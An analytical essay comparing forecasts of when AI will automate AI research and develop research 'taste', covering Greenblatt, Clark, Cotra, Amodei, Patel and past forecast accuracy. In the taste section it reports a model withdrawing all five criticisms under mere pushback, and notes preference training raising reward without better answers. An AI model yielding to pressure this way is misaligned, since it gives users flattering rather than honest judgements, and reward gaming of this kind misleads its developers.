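A company can reach AI R&D parity while its models still have worse judgement than its researchers. For example, its researchers might make 1 unit of progress a month using the AI of 2020, while current AI would make 1.2 units on its own and the researchers and current AI make 3 units together. The company has passed parity because 1.2 is more than 1. But if it dismissed its researchers, its progress would fall by 60%, perhaps because they still choose the projects.

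Greenblatt thinks a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up considerably. His stricter milestone, full automation, arrives when dismissing the researchers would slow progress by only about 5%, so in the example AI alone would have to make 2.85 units. He puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at perhaps 26%, not far below his 30% for parity. He therefore thinks that a company that reaches parity by then will probably have reached full automation too (26 / 30 ≈ 87%).

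Clark's milestone is closer to full automation than to parity, so the forecast to compare with his 60% is Greenblatt's 26%. Since both figures are for the end of 2028, the two forecasters really do disagree.

The broader milestones require judgement in areas other than AI research. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's definition of "powerful AI", which requires AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. This is the same idea as Amodei's country of geniuses. Unlike Patel's "every field", it allows for a few fields where models learn slowly. Cotra and Greenblatt also forecast parity in producing and improving AI, including the factories, mines and power it depends on. Cotra's median for this is mid-2032, more than two years after her date for research alone. Greenblatt's is late 2034, but his version also requires AI to be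 better at winning wars, which adds strategy and logistics.

The forecasts for TED-AI are easier to compare. Greenblatt's median is around 2034, and the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance before 2028. Greenblatt's definition is slightly stricter because it explicitly includes beating the best human experts in any important research field. That difference seems too small to explain a gap of about six years. He also made his forecast before METR's study and might give an earlier date now.

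### What the disagreements rest on

Amodei's confidence depends mostly on skills transferring from tasks with automated scores to tasks without them. In his interview with Patel, he attributes about half of his 10% doubt to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories. The rest concerns tasks that are hard to verify, which he calls his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty". If no upheaval happens, his figures imply a chance of about 95% (90 / 95) that AI will master such tasks within ten years. He expects AI to handle software engineering from start to finish in one or two years.

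He is almost certain about the harder tasks because he thinks skill already carries over to them. The published experiments do not justify this much confidence. They used small models, whose skill usually carried over only partly. Anthropic may have better evidence from larger models.

Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project agree that research taste is a major obstacle but disagree about how long it will remain one. In the spring, Greenblatt thought models were at least several years from matching top human experts' taste. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace those experts in research in 2027. The 20-month gap between Bodkin's two dates comes entirely from how fast one part of taste improves. TasteVal's recent trend supports faster improvement, though only for problems that have a score.

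Patel's earlier forecast depended on the supply of training signals, because he thought models would have to learn on the job. In December 2025, he guessed that human-level learning of this kind might take another five to ten years, or until the end of 2030 at the earliest. The date in his new forecast is no later than that, and the forecast covers every field.

The speed-up of research accounts for most of the revisions in November. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi, while METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. If a milestone is six years away at the old pace, a constant speed-up of 1.2 would shorten the wait to five years, and a constant speed-up of 2 would shorten it to three.

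Some of that acceleration may have other causes. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, but companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. METR also cautions, according to Infobae, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

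### The best case for early dates

The best argument for 2027 or 2028 is that models only have to become good enough at AI research to speed it up, and the faster research can then improve their judgement in other fields.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled supports the first step. thezvi says that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had put the chance of acceleration like this at only about 4%. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's records of how much of its research its models lead. On that trend, the models would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

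Forecasts of lasting obstacles have also failed recently. Wiblin recalls commentators arguing in October 2025 that AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, could learn continually or had a new design. Two months later, programmers were giving coding agents substantial projects. As far as Wiblin could see, nobody had made progress on the supposed obstacles. Developers had used more computing power and data, and models had become less likely to fail at each step.

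The weakest step in the argument is from faster AI research to good judgement in other fields. Coding agents improved where feedback was plentiful, so their success does not show that models can improve as easily at tasks without automated scores. Faster research would help developers find better ways to learn from scarce evidence, but they would still have to gather that evidence.

### The best case for late dates

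Patel (2025) begins the case for later dates in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* by asking why companies pay to teach models particular software, a question he later put to Amodei. He argues that this training is a waste of money if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-like AI is not close if they won't. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares spending billions on examples from doctors and other experts to building the "expert systems" of earlier decades, into which programmers wrote experts' knowledge by hand.

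One reply is that this training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that an AI researcher does not need to make consultants' slides, so companies that pay to train models on that task must expect them to keep generalising poorly.

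The companies' spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A company that expects models to learn on the job in three years can still profit from selling a model that makes good slides this year, and a company that is unsure has reason to pay for both kinds of work. Patel also accepts that it is efficient to teach common tools once, during training, rather than separately for each customer. His stronger point is that models need much more practice than people do. This fits with small models' poor transfer between environments and with Naam's estimate that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks is only 16 minutes.

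Wiblin thinks that even in AI research, the long, messy parts could lag behind software engineering by many years. METR's later report found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, which is direct evidence of such a lag. The report came out ten days after the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward.

Few people who make these arguments now expect a very long delay. One reader of Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research said large software projects succeed mainly because they are easy to divide, but still said a more conservative extrapolation suggested two to four years until AI strictly outperforms people on projects done entirely by computer.

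### Will models never have good taste?

The blog The Algorithmic Bridge argues that AI will never develop good taste, for commercial reasons. It defines taste as mainly the ability to find most things intolerable and to keep that opinion when other people object. AI companies make money from assistants that are agreeable to everybody, and a model that insisted a customer's favourite film was bad would drive that customer away. Companies will therefore keep training models to give in, the blog argues. Its author sent the essay to Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which found five flaws and withdrew all five when he argued back.

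The incentive to build agreeable models applies mainly to chatbots for the general public. Companies do train models on people's preferences, and DeepSeek's experience shows that too much of this training can raise the reward without improving the answers. But a publisher that gets 5,000 manuscripts a year and prints 20 would gladly pay for a model that rejected the right 4,980, even if the writers complained. An AI company has an even stronger reason to want a strict judge of research ideas, since each bad idea that a model accepts wastes computing power. The same company can sell an agreeable assistant to the public and a strict one to publishers.

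Firmness is also a poor test of taste, because a model that rejected everything and never gave in would pass. The blog points out that Virginia Woolf despised *Ulysses* and Vladimir Nabokov considered it the century's greatest prose. Both were firm, but neither opinion settles how good the book is. Research taste is different because events can show that a researcher was wrong, so one who won't abandon a favourite idea after three failed experiments has worse taste than one who will.

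Developers could probably train models to hold their ground. They could ask a model for a verdict on a story, reply with either a sound objection or empty pressure, and reward it for changing its mind only after the sound objection. They would know which replies were sound because they would have written them. One reader of the essay similarly said it had basically given the formula for building an AI with taste. The author concedes that AI is not inherently incapable of taste and might acquire it if profit no longer governed the companies' decisions. The argument is therefore a reason to expect popular chatbots to stay agreeable, but not to think that models can never judge well.

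### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on checkable work. Greenblatt first estimated that time horizons were 4 times longer on easily checked software work, then had to raise his estimate to 20 times. At one doubling every four months, that error equals about nine months of progress. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he thought that full automation of AI research before 2028 would most likely require a trend-breaking advance. By the following spring, he had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from 15% to almost 30%.

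Cotra's estimates became outdated even faster. In January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. In February, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. She then wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and raised her guess to over 100 hours. Both forecasts may prove impossible to check, because METR has too few tasks long enough to measure such horizons reliably.

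Karpathy's ten-year forecast also looked too long within two months, at least for programming. By December 2025 he was saying that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. This reversal concerned checkable work, so it does not show that he had changed his mind about other tasks. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months was more accurate. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and some other companies, but he also called it a very weak criterion, since programmers do much more than write code.

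The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panels have also underestimated gains on benchmarks. But forecasts sometimes overestimate progress. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the expected date for "weakly general AI" has moved later.

Some forecasts of milestones that require judgement have been too optimistic. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. With only a few months left, ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that METR found that AI could not make the most important contributions to model training by itself. According to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Amodei said in 2023 that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Many people would say that this has come true, but he named no test for deciding whether it had.

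Forecasters may therefore have underestimated progress on checkable work and overestimated it on work that requires judgement. The evidence for this is thin. Anthropic was more optimistic than most forecasters from the start, so the difference may reflect who made each forecast more than the type of work being forecast.

A single outcome will not settle which forecaster was right. *AI #194*, by thezvi, advises preparing both for drastic change in 2027 and for a fairly normal world in 2029. A well-calibrated forecaster should see half of all events happen later than his median. Clark gives a 60% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and Greenblatt gives 26%. If it is not, Clark's Brier score would be 0.36 and Greenblatt's 0.07, where lower is better. If it is, the scores would be 0.16 and 0.55. Neither result would show whether judgement was the deciding factor,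 because the milestone also depends on coding, computing power and money.

Cotra's forecast has the same problem. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. That almost certainly won't happen, which is consistent with her forecast but gives little evidence about whether her view of research judgement is right.

No forecast specifically about judgement on hard-to-check work seems to have been scored yet. Astral Codex Ten's prediction that general models would match top human forecasters by the end of 2026 can be scored soon, but it concerns questions that eventually get definite answers. Anson Ho's forecast is a better test. He gives a 50% chance that a model will write a usable newsletter article for Epoch AI by late 2028 or early 2029. His colleagues can give each new model the same assignment, and an editor who does not know who wrote the drafts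 can decide whether any is good enough to publish.
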